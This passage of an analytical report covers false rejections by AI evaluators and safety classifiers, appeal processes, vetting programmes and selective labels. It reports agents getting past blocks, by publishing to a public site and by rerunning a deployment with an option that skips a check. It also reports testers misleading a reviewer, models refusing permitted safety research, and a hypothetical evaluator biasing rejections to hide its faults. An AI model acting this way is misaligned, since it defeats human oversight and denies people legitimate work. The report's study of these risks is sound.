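The second stage can release an action that the first one flagged, but it can't block an action that the first one let through. The final rejections are therefore a subset of the first stage's rejections. Let *u* be the share of wrong blocks that the second stage upholds and *v* the share of correct blocks that it upholds. Then

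final false rejection rate = first-stage rate × *u*

final catch rate = first-stage catch rate × *v*.

Neither share can exceed 1, so reviewing only the rejections cannot raise either rate, and it lowers both if it releases some actions of each kind. Here *u* is 0.4/8.5, or about 5%, and *v* is 83/93.4, or about 89%, so the second stage released nearly all the harmless actions that the first stage had rejected and about one in nine of the overeager ones.

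That large gap suggests that the second stage did more than loosen the threshold. By the signal detection formulas from earlier, *d′* rises from about 2.9 to 3.6. If Anthropic had kept the first stage alone and loosened it until it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, by the same formulas it would have caught about 59% of the overeager actions instead of 83%. This estimate is rough because it assumes bell-shaped distributions of suspicion.

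Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how rare bad actions are. If 1 action in 1,000 is bad, the second stage prevents about 8,100 false blocks in every 100,000 actions but lets through about 10 more bad ones. At that rate, it is worthwhile unless a false acceptance does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false block.

The 17% represents only about nine missed overeager actions out of 52, five or six more than the first stage missed. The first stage's 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of cases, perhaps because Anthropic averaged several runs. The invented leaks are stronger evidence that misses increased, since misses there rose from 18 to 57 in 1,000.

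In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not authorised it to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. These errors now affect more people because auto mode had become the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

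### Better evidence

Giving an evaluator better evidence can reduce both false rejections and false approvals, but more material doesn't always help. When Anthropic added the agent's own messages and the output of its tools to the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages and left only the agent's commands, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for, because it needs the user's messages to recognise permission.

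A code reviewer that sees only the changed lines has to guess whether another file relies on the old behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues compared a GPT-5 reviewer limited to the changed lines with one that could read the whole repository and run code. People rated their comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. The reviewer with full access caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

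OpenAI only partly measured missed faults. Counting serious problems shows which reviewer finds more, but not how many both missed. In a separate test, the researchers used bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the test could not include bugs that no AI reviewer had found. A small computing budget was enough to find many of the bugs, and a larger one mostly reduced false alarms.

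*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a later experiment that measured both errors on the same code. Three Claude models reviewed 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's official tests, but stricter tests and a check of the labels classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could read the repository and write and run their own tests. The researchers varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

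| Model | Wrong patches accepted (of 55): low effort | Medium | High | Correct patches rejected (of 35): low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 | 26 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 | 33 | 27 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 | 35 | 28 | 2 | 7 | 4 |

For Opus, more effort cut false acceptances by a third without adding any false rejections, which suggests it got better at telling correct patches from wrong ones. Nearly all of that gain came between low and medium effort, which cost about five cents more per review. At medium effort, Haiku accepted fewer wrong patches than at low effort but rejected five more correct ones, so the rise in false rejections mostly offset the drop in false acceptances.

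With only 35 correct patches, two rejections are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. The labels are a bigger problem, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Some of the patches counted as false acceptances may therefore have been correct. Without those 32 patches, the benefit of high effort over low is no longer clear for any of the models by the test that Shen and colleagues had chosen. Opus may also have remembered some of the official fixes. Given only the bug reports, it reproduced 67% of the fixes' changed lines that the reports didn't contain.

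Opus rejected about 6% of correct patches, while the models that Jin and Chen tested without code execution rejected at least a fifth of correct programs. The difference can't all be attributed to running code, because the Claude models are also newer and were told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Shen and colleagues did not test a version without tools. The low false rejection rate did not make this a strong check, since even their best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

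Sometimes an evaluator has the evidence it needs, but nothing shows what that evidence is about. In the restaurant tasks of Chen and colleagues, naming the restaurant in each review cut the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds (plausibly between about one-third and five-sixths), after allowing for differences between models and between the accounts that came with the recommendations. Every combination of model, account and labelling still caught at least 94.7% of the faulty recommendations. These faults were easy to catch, so it's unclear how labels would affect the detection of subtle ones. Still, a developer whose software discards the source of each piece of evidence has little reason not to restore it.

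### Asking for less explanation

Asking only for a verdict also reduces false rejections, but mostly by making the evaluator more lenient. In Jin and Chen's tests, every model accepted more buggy programs on both of the larger collections when the prompt asked only for a yes or no than when it also required an explanation and a fix. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 2.4% of the buggy programs instead of 0.6%, and Llama 3.1 8B accepted 17.1% instead of 6.1%. The shorter prompt made Gemini more lenient but no better at telling good programs from bad, since its *d′* was about 2.0 with either prompt.

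All three of Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict before the reasons, so these results do not show that this order is better than the reverse. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared the same models with and without reasoning before the decision. One was a version of Llama 3 8B trained to detect unsafe text. The researchers scored each text by the probability that the model gave to the word "unsafe", then set the threshold so that the model wrongly flagged no more than 1% of safe texts. Under that limit, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it, even though reasoning improved its overall accuracy.

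Reasoning made the model extremely confident in both its correct and its mistaken verdicts. In one example from another test, the estimated probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Requiring higher confidence before rejecting work can't filter out false rejections that score as high as correct ones.

The effect was not universal. On a set of COVID-19 questions, where the task was to spot answers the source text didn't support, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the bad answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, again with at most 1% false rejections. Averaging the scores from both methods raised the share caught to 79.2%. Anthropic's second stage also reasons before deciding, and it reversed most of the wrong blocks. The models in *Reasoning's Razor* are older and mostly much smaller, so a developer should test both orders on its own evaluator.

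### Testing the objection

When an evaluator claims that a program is broken and offers a repair, a developer can run both versions to see whether the repair changes anything. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs both on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. The outcome depends on which version passes.

- If both pass and behave alike on the extra tests, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the rejection to an acceptance.
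- If the original passes and the fix fails, the evaluator has broken a working program, and the filter also accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the evaluator judge again up to twice, with the failed tests as guidance. If that settles nothing, the original verdict stands.

The table gives averages for the five models when given the prompt that asks for an explanation and a fix. The false acceptance averages are calculated from each model's rates.

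| Collection | False rejections before | After | False acceptances before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

This is a large reduction in false rejections for a small rise in false acceptances. The rise was largest on QuixBugs. Jin and Chen attribute this to thin tests that some buggy programs pass. Like Anthropic's second stage, the filter acts only on rejections, so it can't catch a bug that the evaluator missed. Gemini's false acceptances fell slightly on two collections, probably because of variation between runs.

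The filter used the benchmark's own reference tests, which most reviewers don't have. A team with tests that good could run them and would hardly need a language model's opinion. In ordinary code review, the filter would depend on the project's existing tests and any that a model writes, and Jin and Chen did not report how well it works with only those. The principle should still apply when an objection can be tested, such as a claim that the code crashes on a particular input. It helps much less with a complaint that a report is unclear or a plan is too risky.

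### Softer instructions and a pool of severe cases

Repeating a judgment can remove mistakes that an evaluator makes only some of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues, who run the MagicSchool evaluators, used panels in which one model judges the same response up to five times with the same instructions. The panel fails a response only if every run fails it, and stops as soon as one run passes it, so most good responses need only one run.

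An evaluator that wrongly rejects 5% of good work and catches 90% of bad work could be run three times, with work rejected only if all three runs reject it. If the runs were independent, it would then wrongly reject about 0.01% of good work and catch 73% of bad work. Letting an author submit work three times would have the same effect. In practice, the runs often agreed. For three of the most important evaluators, going from one run to three cut flags by only about 40% on average, whereas independent errors at their low flag rates would have almost disappeared. The team did not separately report how many real faults the panels missed. It also warns that this rule would be inappropriate for front-line moderation, where a single lenient run could let something harmful reach a user.

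Rewriting the evaluators' instructions seems to have helped more. The team told evaluators to fail a response only for an unambiguous fault, or only for one that dominated the response, or to judge the response as a whole instead of failing it for any one item on a checklist. For example, the evaluator for excessive praise used to fail any response with three flattering phrases close together, so it failed warm feedback that also gave a student specific corrections. It now fails a response only if at least five such phrases visibly crowd out the teaching.

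Instructions like these can easily become too lenient. To guard against this, the team kept a pool of 570 severe cases, 12 to 79 for each evaluator. People reviewed every case and kept only those with an unmistakable fault. The team tested each proposed set of instructions on the pool and on a larger number of ordinary cases. For the evaluators that cover the most serious faults, it rejected any set that missed even one severe case. Among the sets that passed, it preferred the one that raised the fewest flags on the ordinary cases.

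The check stopped some changes. One proposed version of the student safety evaluator passed a response that answered a student's academic question but ignored a clear sign of distress in the same message, so the team discarded it. The pool also showed that some evaluators had been too lenient. The evaluator for mathematical errors had caught only 73.3% of its severe cases, so the team made its wording stricter while softening that of other evaluators.

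Testing an evaluator on severe cases can show that it meets a minimum standard, but not that it catches as much bad work as before. An evaluator that catches all 12 severe cases in a pool could still have a true catch rate as low as about 74% on cases of that kind. More importantly, an evaluator told to fail a response only for faults that dominate it will, by design, pass a long and otherwise good answer that contains one false sentence, and the severe cases would not reveal that loss. A developer whose evaluator holds a veto would need a second pool of cases with moderate faults, and would have to decide in advance how many more of those it could accept missing.

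### Comparing two evaluators fairly

Suppose evaluator A catches 90% of bad work and wrongly rejects 6% of good work, while evaluator B catches 80% and wrongly rejects 3%. B looks gentler, but it may only have a looser threshold. If its scores follow the usual bell curves, tightening B until it also catches 90% would raise its false rejection rate to about 7.5%, which makes A the better evaluator at that catch rate. A fair comparison therefore holds the catch rate fixed:

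1. Collect good and bad work from the setting where the evaluator will operate, including faults that are hard to spot. Label all of it by the same rules and split it into two halves.
2. Decide what share of bad work the evaluator has to catch, based on the harm that a miss would do.
3. On the first half, adjust each evaluator's threshold until it catches that share.
4. On the second half, check that both evaluators still catch about the same share, then compare their false rejection rates.

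Setting thresholds on one half of the data and testing on the other keeps an evaluator from looking good only because someone tuned it to the test cases. The number of bad examples usually limits how precisely a test can measure an evaluator. Measuring a catch rate near 90% to within three percentage points takes roughly 400 bad examples, so Anthropic's 52 would be far too few.

Step 3 requires a score that the tester can adjust, and a model's stated confidence is a poor one. Chegini and colleagues tested QwQ-32B without reasoning and limited it to 1% false rejections. It caught 30.6% of unsafe texts when they used the probabilities behind its answer, but only 10.0% when they used its stated confidence. Stated confidence tends to take only a few different values, which leaves few places to set a threshold. If a company doesn't reveal the probabilities, a tester can vary the instructions instead.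 Trębacz and colleagues did this with requests that ranged from reporting only the most critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

Whether an evaluator does better with or without reasoning can depend on the catch rate used for the comparison. *Reasoning's Razor* found that reasoning usually did worse when very few false rejections were allowed, but caught up as more were allowed. A tester who chose the catch rate after seeing the results could therefore make either version look better.

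## How should wrongly rejected work get a second hearing?

Even a well-tuned evaluator will reject some good work, so authors need a way to appeal. An appeal should go to a person, a different system, or a test that the work either passes or fails. If the evaluator decided the appeal itself, it could give final approval, which a veto is not supposed to allow. It may also repeat its mistake, as the checkers that rejected every solution did in Yin and colleagues' tests. The evaluator can still withdraw an objection, as long as the work then goes to whoever would have had to approve it anyway.

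Most of what AI companies offer after a rejection falls short of an appeal, because nobody asks whether the rejection was right.

| What happens after a rejection | Who decides | Cost to the author of good work |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets a reason and tries another way | The agent, under the same evaluator | A retry, and sometimes a worse method |
| The software asks the user | The user | Waiting, and the effort of checking |
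| The run ends | Nobody | The rest of the task |
| A weaker model answers | Nobody | A worse answer |
| The company vets the person and relaxes its safeguards | The company's staff | Paperwork, and days or weeks of waiting |
| The rule allows no exceptions | Nobody | The whole request |

### Trying another way

When Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not try to bypass the block. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex also explains its denials. Trębacz and colleagues report that, in internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of those denials.

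Letting an agent try another approach after a rejection makes false rejections less harmful, but it doesn't show which rejections were false. Suppose an evaluator wrongly stops an agent from deleting a temporary folder, and the agent renames the folder instead. The task continues, but nobody learns that the deletion was harmless, and the evaluator will probably block the same command next time.

It can also be hard to tell a safer path from a way round the rules. Anthropic reports that an agent working inside the company failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic's incident log describes another case, in which a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent reran it with an option that skipped the check. Trębacz and colleagues explain that an agent built to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary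 as one more obstacle. They monitor Codex for attempts to game its reviewer, and they end a run after repeated denials partly to discourage such attempts.

### Asking the user

Claude Code asks the user to decide after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent runs from a script with no user to ask, it ends the process. Anthropic describes the limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something its user would not want, but false rejections count towards it too. At a false rejection rate of 0.4%, 5,000 harmless checked actions produce about 20 false blocks. If the errors are independent, false blocks alone have roughly an even chance of ending an unattended run of that length.

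Users are also poor judges of appeals. They approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in an Anthropic experiment, paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through. If people treat a blocked command like an ordinary prompt, they will reverse nearly every rejection that reaches them, including the correct ones. They may look more carefully at a command that a classifier has already blocked, but the experiment did not test that.

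Users can also challenge a block without waiting for the limit. According to Anthropic's configuration guide for auto mode, Claude Code keeps a list of recent denials, and the user can tell the agent to retry an action from it. Each denial names the rule the action matched, such as "Production Deploy". For most rules, a clear statement from the user counts as new evidence. For example, "force-push this branch" is specific enough to let the agent overwrite the branch's history, but "clean up the repo" is too vague.

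When Claude Code's classifier repeatedly blocks the same destination, it usually lacks context. The user can add the destination to a trusted list, which reverses the false rejection and prevents later ones. Sometimes the classifier gives no usable verdict, for instance because a separate safety check refused the classifier's own request. Claude Code then blocks the action without adding it to the list of recent denials, so anyone who estimated false rejections from that list would miss these blocks.

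### Falling back to a weaker model

A fallback leaves the rejection in place but lowers *R*, the cost of rejecting good work. In the earlier example where *A* is 99, a weaker model that can do most of the job might cut *R* from 20 to 4, which would lower the threshold from about 17% to about 4%. A company with a good fallback can therefore justify a stricter classifier.

How far *R* drops depends on what the user needs. The weaker model may explain a common illness nearly as well as the stronger one, but it may lack the specific ability a scientist needs. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its remaining fallbacks left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

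According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a conversation that falls back to a weaker model stays there until the user switches back, and switching back may trigger the same safeguard because the original request is still there. The classifiers also check files, search results and the model's stored memory, so the text that triggered the fallback may not be the user's own. Anthropic suggests editing the message, but this is hard to do well without knowing which words triggered the safeguard.

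Software that uses Claude through Anthropic's programming interface has no fallback unless its developer sets one up. Without one, a blocked request returns the standard success code, and a separate field gives the reason for stopping. A program that checks only the code could treat the block as a finished answer, and nobody would know there was anything to appeal.

### Vetting the person

Another approach is to find out who is asking. The classifiers that blocked Hugging Face's log analysis could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, and reading the request more carefully might not have helped. Anthropic and OpenAI both relax their cybersecurity safeguards for people they have vetted. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's overview of its Daybreak programme.

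| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised high-risk testing of systems such as power grids | None |
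| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | None given |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access only if it shows that it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers. It must also supply a recent work document or client reference. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key. These checks make it harder for attackers to pose as defenders, but they also exclude some legitimate workers. A penetration tester who applies to either company as an individual can't get the tier meant for penetration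 testing, however good their evidence is.

Verification is too slow for an emergency unless people apply in advance. Incident response falls under Anthropic's lowest tier, which has a target approval time of two days. The intruder's recorded actions at Hugging Face covered five days, so a responder who first applied after hitting a block would have spent much of that time waiting. Anthropic reduces the delay for applicants to its higher tiers by giving them any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their application.

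Vetted users still get false rejections. In an email about its programme, Anthropic (2026) tells them to check that they are using the approved account and that the work falls within their approval, and then to submit the block through a special form. This is the closest of these routes to a real appeal because staff review the specific block. They also use the feedback to refine the safeguards. Other users can send feedback about a block, which may improve the classifier later but doesn't reopen their request.

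People who fail the vetting have less recourse. Anthropic lets them apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. At OpenAI, some applicants can try verification again, but according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. The guide also describes how OpenAI corrected a technical fault in verification and removed access from the individual accounts affected. OpenAI apologised, but those users had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

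Vetting doesn't always cover the best models either. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on Astra or the newer GPT-6.2 models, so a vetted defender has to choose between fewer refusals and a more capable model. Neither company's guide gives the share of applicants accepted or the rate at which approved users are still wrongly blocked, so outsiders can't judge how well the programmes correct false rejections.

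### The same problem in biology

In biology, even a full description of the work may not separate good uses from bad ones. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and their questions might resemble those of someone who wanted a poison.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it had set up a biology access programme with the US government, but according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, scientists could not yet enrol. By then, Fable 5 had been blocking professional biology for almost three months, except for the weeks when it was offline. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that researchers can now apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which is for organisations that do legitimate life sciences research.

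OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The programme is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, and the company considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. The terms of OpenAI's trusted access for biology research limit customers to the activities described in their approved applications, so a laboratory whose project changes direction might have to apply again.

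*Know Your Scientist* (2026) defends this reliance on institutions. It proposes that AI companies treat researchers as banks treat customers, by verifying their identities and then watching for suspicious activity. Universities and companies already vet their scientists through hiring, training and biosafety review, so an AI company could build on that work. It would keep monitoring researchers after approval because an identity check cannot detect gradual misuse. It would still need verified identities to know who is responsible for any misuse it finds.

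The monitoring makes it safer to grant access, but vetted users give up some privacy. Anthropic, for example, normally requires members of its cybersecurity programme to let it retain their data. Relying on institutions also means that an independent biologist may have no way to apply, even with a harmless project.

### Requests that nobody can unlock

Some rejections have no appeal by design. Every tier of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage and mass destruction of data. Ransomware development stays blocked even for vetted users. In Claude Code, neither a user's stated intent nor a custom exception can override a hard deny.

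An absolute rule gives attackers no exceptions to argue for, and it makes sense if almost no good work falls under it. An author whose work is rejected under such a rule can complain that the rule should make an exception, or that the evaluator misread the work and the rule never covered it. A company can refuse to hear the first complaint and still hear the second.

Claude Code's settings let people correct a wrongful rejection by its classifier without weakening its rule against leaks. By default, the classifier trusts only the current project and its configured code repositories, so it may treat an upload to the company's own cloud storage as a leak. No user can persuade it to approve a leak, but the user or an administrator can add the company's storage to the list of trusted destinations.

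### What appeal figures measure

Appeals on a larger scale already exist outside AI development. The EU's Digital Services Act requires any online service that hosts users' posts to give reasons when it removes one. On all but small platforms, Article 20 also gives users at least six months to challenge the removal free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Article 21 lets these users take the dispute to an independent certified body, which normally has 90 days to decide. If the platform loses, it pays the body's fees, but it doesn't have to follow the decision.

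In 2025, the health policy research organisation KFF reported on denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Insurers had denied 6.4% of the requests for prior approval that they decided in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of those denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials appealed.

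Of every 1,000 denials, about 117 led to an appeal and 96 to a reversal. The other 883 got no second look, so the reversal rate of about four in five among appeals doesn't necessarily hold for all denials. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of mistaken denials could be anywhere from 9.6%, if all 883 were right, to about 98%, if all of them were wrong.

People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which pushes the reversal rate above the error rate. Some people accept a wrong denial because they are ill, don't know they can appeal or doubt that it will help. A reversal may also rest on a document the insurer did not have the first time, in which case the original denial may have been reasonable.

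A random sample avoids the first problem. The US health department's inspector general had experts examine 250 prior approval denials from one week in June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% of such denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate also held in 2023 and every reversal corrected a mistake, nearly three-quarters of wrongly denied requests would have been appealed. That seems too high, so either some reversals probably overturned denials that the experts would have agreed with, or the error rate had risen.

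The reversal rate on appeal may not show how often an AI evaluator wrongly rejects work, because the appealed rejections may not be typical. If engineers appeal 20 of 1,000 rejections and win 16, the evaluator may have been wrong in anywhere from about 2% of its rejections to most of them. The organisation should review a random sample of the rejections that nobody appealed before drawing a conclusion from the 80% reversal rate.

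### Do appeals reward persistence and persuasion?

Someone trying to get bad work accepted may have more reason to appeal than an engineer who can rewrite a rejected change in ten minutes. In the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, the evaluator rejected 48 good changes and 32 bad ones. Suppose a new judge reverses 90% of the false rejections and 10% of the correct ones it reviews. If everyone appeals, the judge restores about 43 good changes and lets in about 3 bad ones. If everyone with a bad change appeals but only a quarter of those with good changes do, the judge still lets in about 3 bad changes but restores only about 11 good ones.

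Making appeals slow or expensive to deter attackers can backfire, because honest authors may give up before the attackers do. One solution that doesn't depend on persistence is to send every rejection to a second judge automatically, as Anthropic does with its two-stage classifier.

Persuasion is harder to deal with. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands. False evidence can also work, as wrong but official-looking records did in Shah and colleagues' experiment.

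A judge that sees only what an agent did, such as Anthropic's command classifier, can't be swayed by the agent's written defence. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier examines the program and ignores the agent's description of it. But the classifier also doesn't see the output of the agent's commands. If an agent cancels a computing job that its user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up, which could decide an appeal.

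The appeal judge should accept new evidence, but only from sources that the agent or applicant doesn't control. Several existing rules work this way. Claude Code's classifier accepts a user's statement that a code repository is public, but it ignores auto mode rules in a project's settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise include its own exceptions. Anthropic asks applicants to its cybersecurity programme for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

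This works less well when the work is itself an argument. Nobody can judge a research report without reading its reasoning, so the appeal judge has to check the report's claims against outside sources. Even then, a fluent report may mislead it.

### Designing an appeal

An appeal process for an AI evaluator needs at least six things.

1. A specific reason. The author should learn which rule the work broke and which part of the work broke it. Naming the passage matters most when the evaluator has reacted to a file or search result that the author didn't write. Detailed reasons can also help an attacker adjust a dangerous request, so for those categories a company may prefer to give the full reason only to the appeal judge.

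2. A fresh judge. A second model should reach its own verdict before it sees the first one. In Yeadon and colleagues' experiment, models that received a false reference answer often claimed to find errors in correct reasoning, and a judge that starts from a mistaken rejection could do the same. If the rejection makes a claim that a test can settle, such as that a program crashes, the test should decide.

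3. New evidence. Many false rejections arise because the evaluator lacked a fact, such as who owns a server, and a judge with the same limited information is likely to repeat the mistake.

4. A time limit that suits the work. Ninety days may be tolerable for a deleted post, but two days is too long during a break-in. The process also needs a rule for appeals that nobody decides in time. An action that is easy to undo could go ahead, while one that can't be undone should stay blocked until somebody has looked at it.

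5. A cap on attempts. Each further hearing gives bad work another chance to pass, so a rejection should get one appeal unless the author has new evidence. The cap should apply to the work and not to the account, or an attacker could simply open another one.

6. A record that improves the evaluator. The record should include the original reason, the new evidence, the decision and the time it took. If reversals usually turn on the same missing fact, the developer can give the evaluator that fact from the start.

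Using appeal records to adjust an evaluator can also make it too lenient, because people rarely appeal against a false acceptance. If a developer adjusts the evaluator only to avoid the rejections that appeals reversed, it will tend to accept more work of every kind. The developer therefore has to test each change on bad work that wasn't used in the adjustment.

Anthropic did something similar when it made its command classifier stricter. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and held back another. Anthropic reports that, after the changes, the classifier caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. After a change based on appeals, a developer would look mainly at the share of previously caught attacks that the evaluator now misses, since this shows how much protection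 has been lost.

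## Could an evaluator do harm by rejections alone, and would anyone notice?

An appeal corrects a single rejection, and only if somebody objects. If an evaluator keeps rejecting one kind of good work, nobody sees the pattern because each author sees only their own rejection. An evaluator can do harm this way even if it never approves anything, because rejecting every option but one has the same result as choosing that one.

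Suppose a coding agent proposes eight acceptable fixes for a fault, and an evaluator rejects seven of them. The engineer with final approval sees one sound fix and accepts it. The veto added no new options, since the process would have allowed that fix anyway, but the evaluator decided which fix went ahead instead of the engineer.

The evaluator doesn't need to see the eight fixes together. If the agent submits them one at a time until one passes, a consistent preference has the same effect. Even a weak preference can matter if the process repeats. Let *s* be the share of good proposals that have some feature, and *r* the rate at which the evaluator wrongly rejects good proposals without it. After *k* rounds, in which each round's proposals resemble the work accepted in the last, the share with the feature is

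*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)ᵏ).

If *s* is 50% and *r* is 10%, the share rises to only about 53% after one round, but to about 74% after ten.

An evaluator can also do harm by delaying one kind of work. An AI code reviewer, for example, may have to judge changes to the software that logs its decisions, or to the tests its developers use to check it. If it wrongly rejects those changes more often than others, whether deliberately or because of a quirk of training, its faults stay hidden for longer. Three such rejections, each adding two working days, would delay a repair by more than a week, and none of them would look unusual.

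People have used vetoes to do harm. In US jury selection, lawyers may dismiss a limited number of prospective jurors without giving a reason. Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers, who is Black, six times for the same four murders. According to PBS's *Supreme Court throws out murder conviction of black inmate*, the prosecutor removed 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors over the six trials. He could not appoint jurors, but his dismissals largely determined the juries' racial make-up.

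Deliberate over-rejection can also pass for high standards. In 1944 the OSS, a US wartime intelligence agency, advised saboteurs in its *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* to insist on perfect work in unimportant products and "send back for refinishing those which have the least flaw". The manual also told them to approve parts with hidden defects, which an evaluator with only a veto can't do.

### What limits this power

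An evaluator can select only from what others propose. If none of the eight fixes contains a back door, the evaluator can't introduce one by rejecting fixes. If only one fix is acceptable, rejecting the bad ones leaves the evaluator nothing to choose between.

Heavy use of the veto also attracts attention. People would soon replace an evaluator that rejected seven-eighths of all good work, so a pattern of false rejections can last only if it is weak or confined to a narrow category. People can inspect the rejected work, override the verdict or ask why a repair has taken so long. These protections are weaker when the author is another AI agent, because people may never see the rejection.

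### Is there a documented case?

There appears to be no documented case of an AI evaluator deliberately rejecting good work to steer a decision or protect itself. The nearest evidence comes from tests of AI research assistants. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute placed four models in simulated jobs at an AI company. The tasks included choosing monitors and preparing training data, and each gave the model a chance to do poor work on purpose.

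The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four. A language model that graded the transcripts flagged some, but people reviewed a subset of these and found that every flag was a false alarm. In most cases the assistant had made a less than ideal choice for a defensible reason. Anyone who uses one model to look for sabotage by another should expect some mistaken accusations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, such as work to make models less inclined to preserve themselves. The refusals depended mainly on the purpose of the research. Whether the research was on the assistant itself or on another model made no difference overall, which counts against self-protection as the explanation. The models refused openly, and they were assistants with no veto over anyone else's work. Still, a model reviewing safety proposals with the same objections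 might reject a disproportionate share of them.

Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage work only when it is confident it won't be detected, so their result is some evidence against deliberate sabotage by these models but can't rule it out.

Skewed selection with no sign of intent is better documented, and it does just as much harm to an applicant who loses a job because of it. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a hiring study with 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations, in which language models favoured applications written by a model from their own family, regardless of quality. The reported bias ranged from 67% to 82%, depending on the model.

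### Rejected work leaves no results

Rejected code usually never runs, so the record contains only a plausible reason for the rejection, with no outcome to compare it with. That record looks the same whether the evaluator honestly misread the code or was deliberately obstructing the work.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and they have studied it most in bail and lending. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem at a company he advised that made very small loans. When an AI system would have refused a loan that the loan officers made, he could check its decision because the company knew whether the borrower repaid. When the system would have approved a loan that the officers refused, he could not check because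 no one knew whether the applicant would have repaid. He adds that the visible errors mostly hurt the lender and the invisible ones mostly hurt the applicant. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including medical testing, hiring and content moderation.

The missing outcomes also make it hard to judge a replacement evaluator. Suppose an evaluator rejected 1,000 of 20,000 submissions, and a proposed successor would have accepted 600 of the rejected ones. Based on the records alone, anywhere from none to all of those 600 acceptances could be false.

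Retraining can go wrong for the same reason. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, describes training a new model a year after the first went into use. The new model performed much worse in testing, though the method and the amount of data were the same. The first model had been blocking payments all year, so the data no longer showed what would happen without it. Changes in criminals' behaviour could not explain so large a drop in performance.

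Lenders have tried to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. One method trains a model on accepted applicants and uses its predictions in place of the missing outcomes. Another groups rejected applicants by score and assumes they would have defaulted somewhat more often than accepted applicants with similar scores. Both methods can fail if the original decisions depended on something nobody recorded, such as a loan officer's impression.

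An AI evaluator has an advantage here because its developers can store everything it read. But if it rejects everything above a fixed level of suspicion, there is no accepted work above that level, so developers can only estimate how the rejected work would have turned out by extrapolating from less suspicious work.

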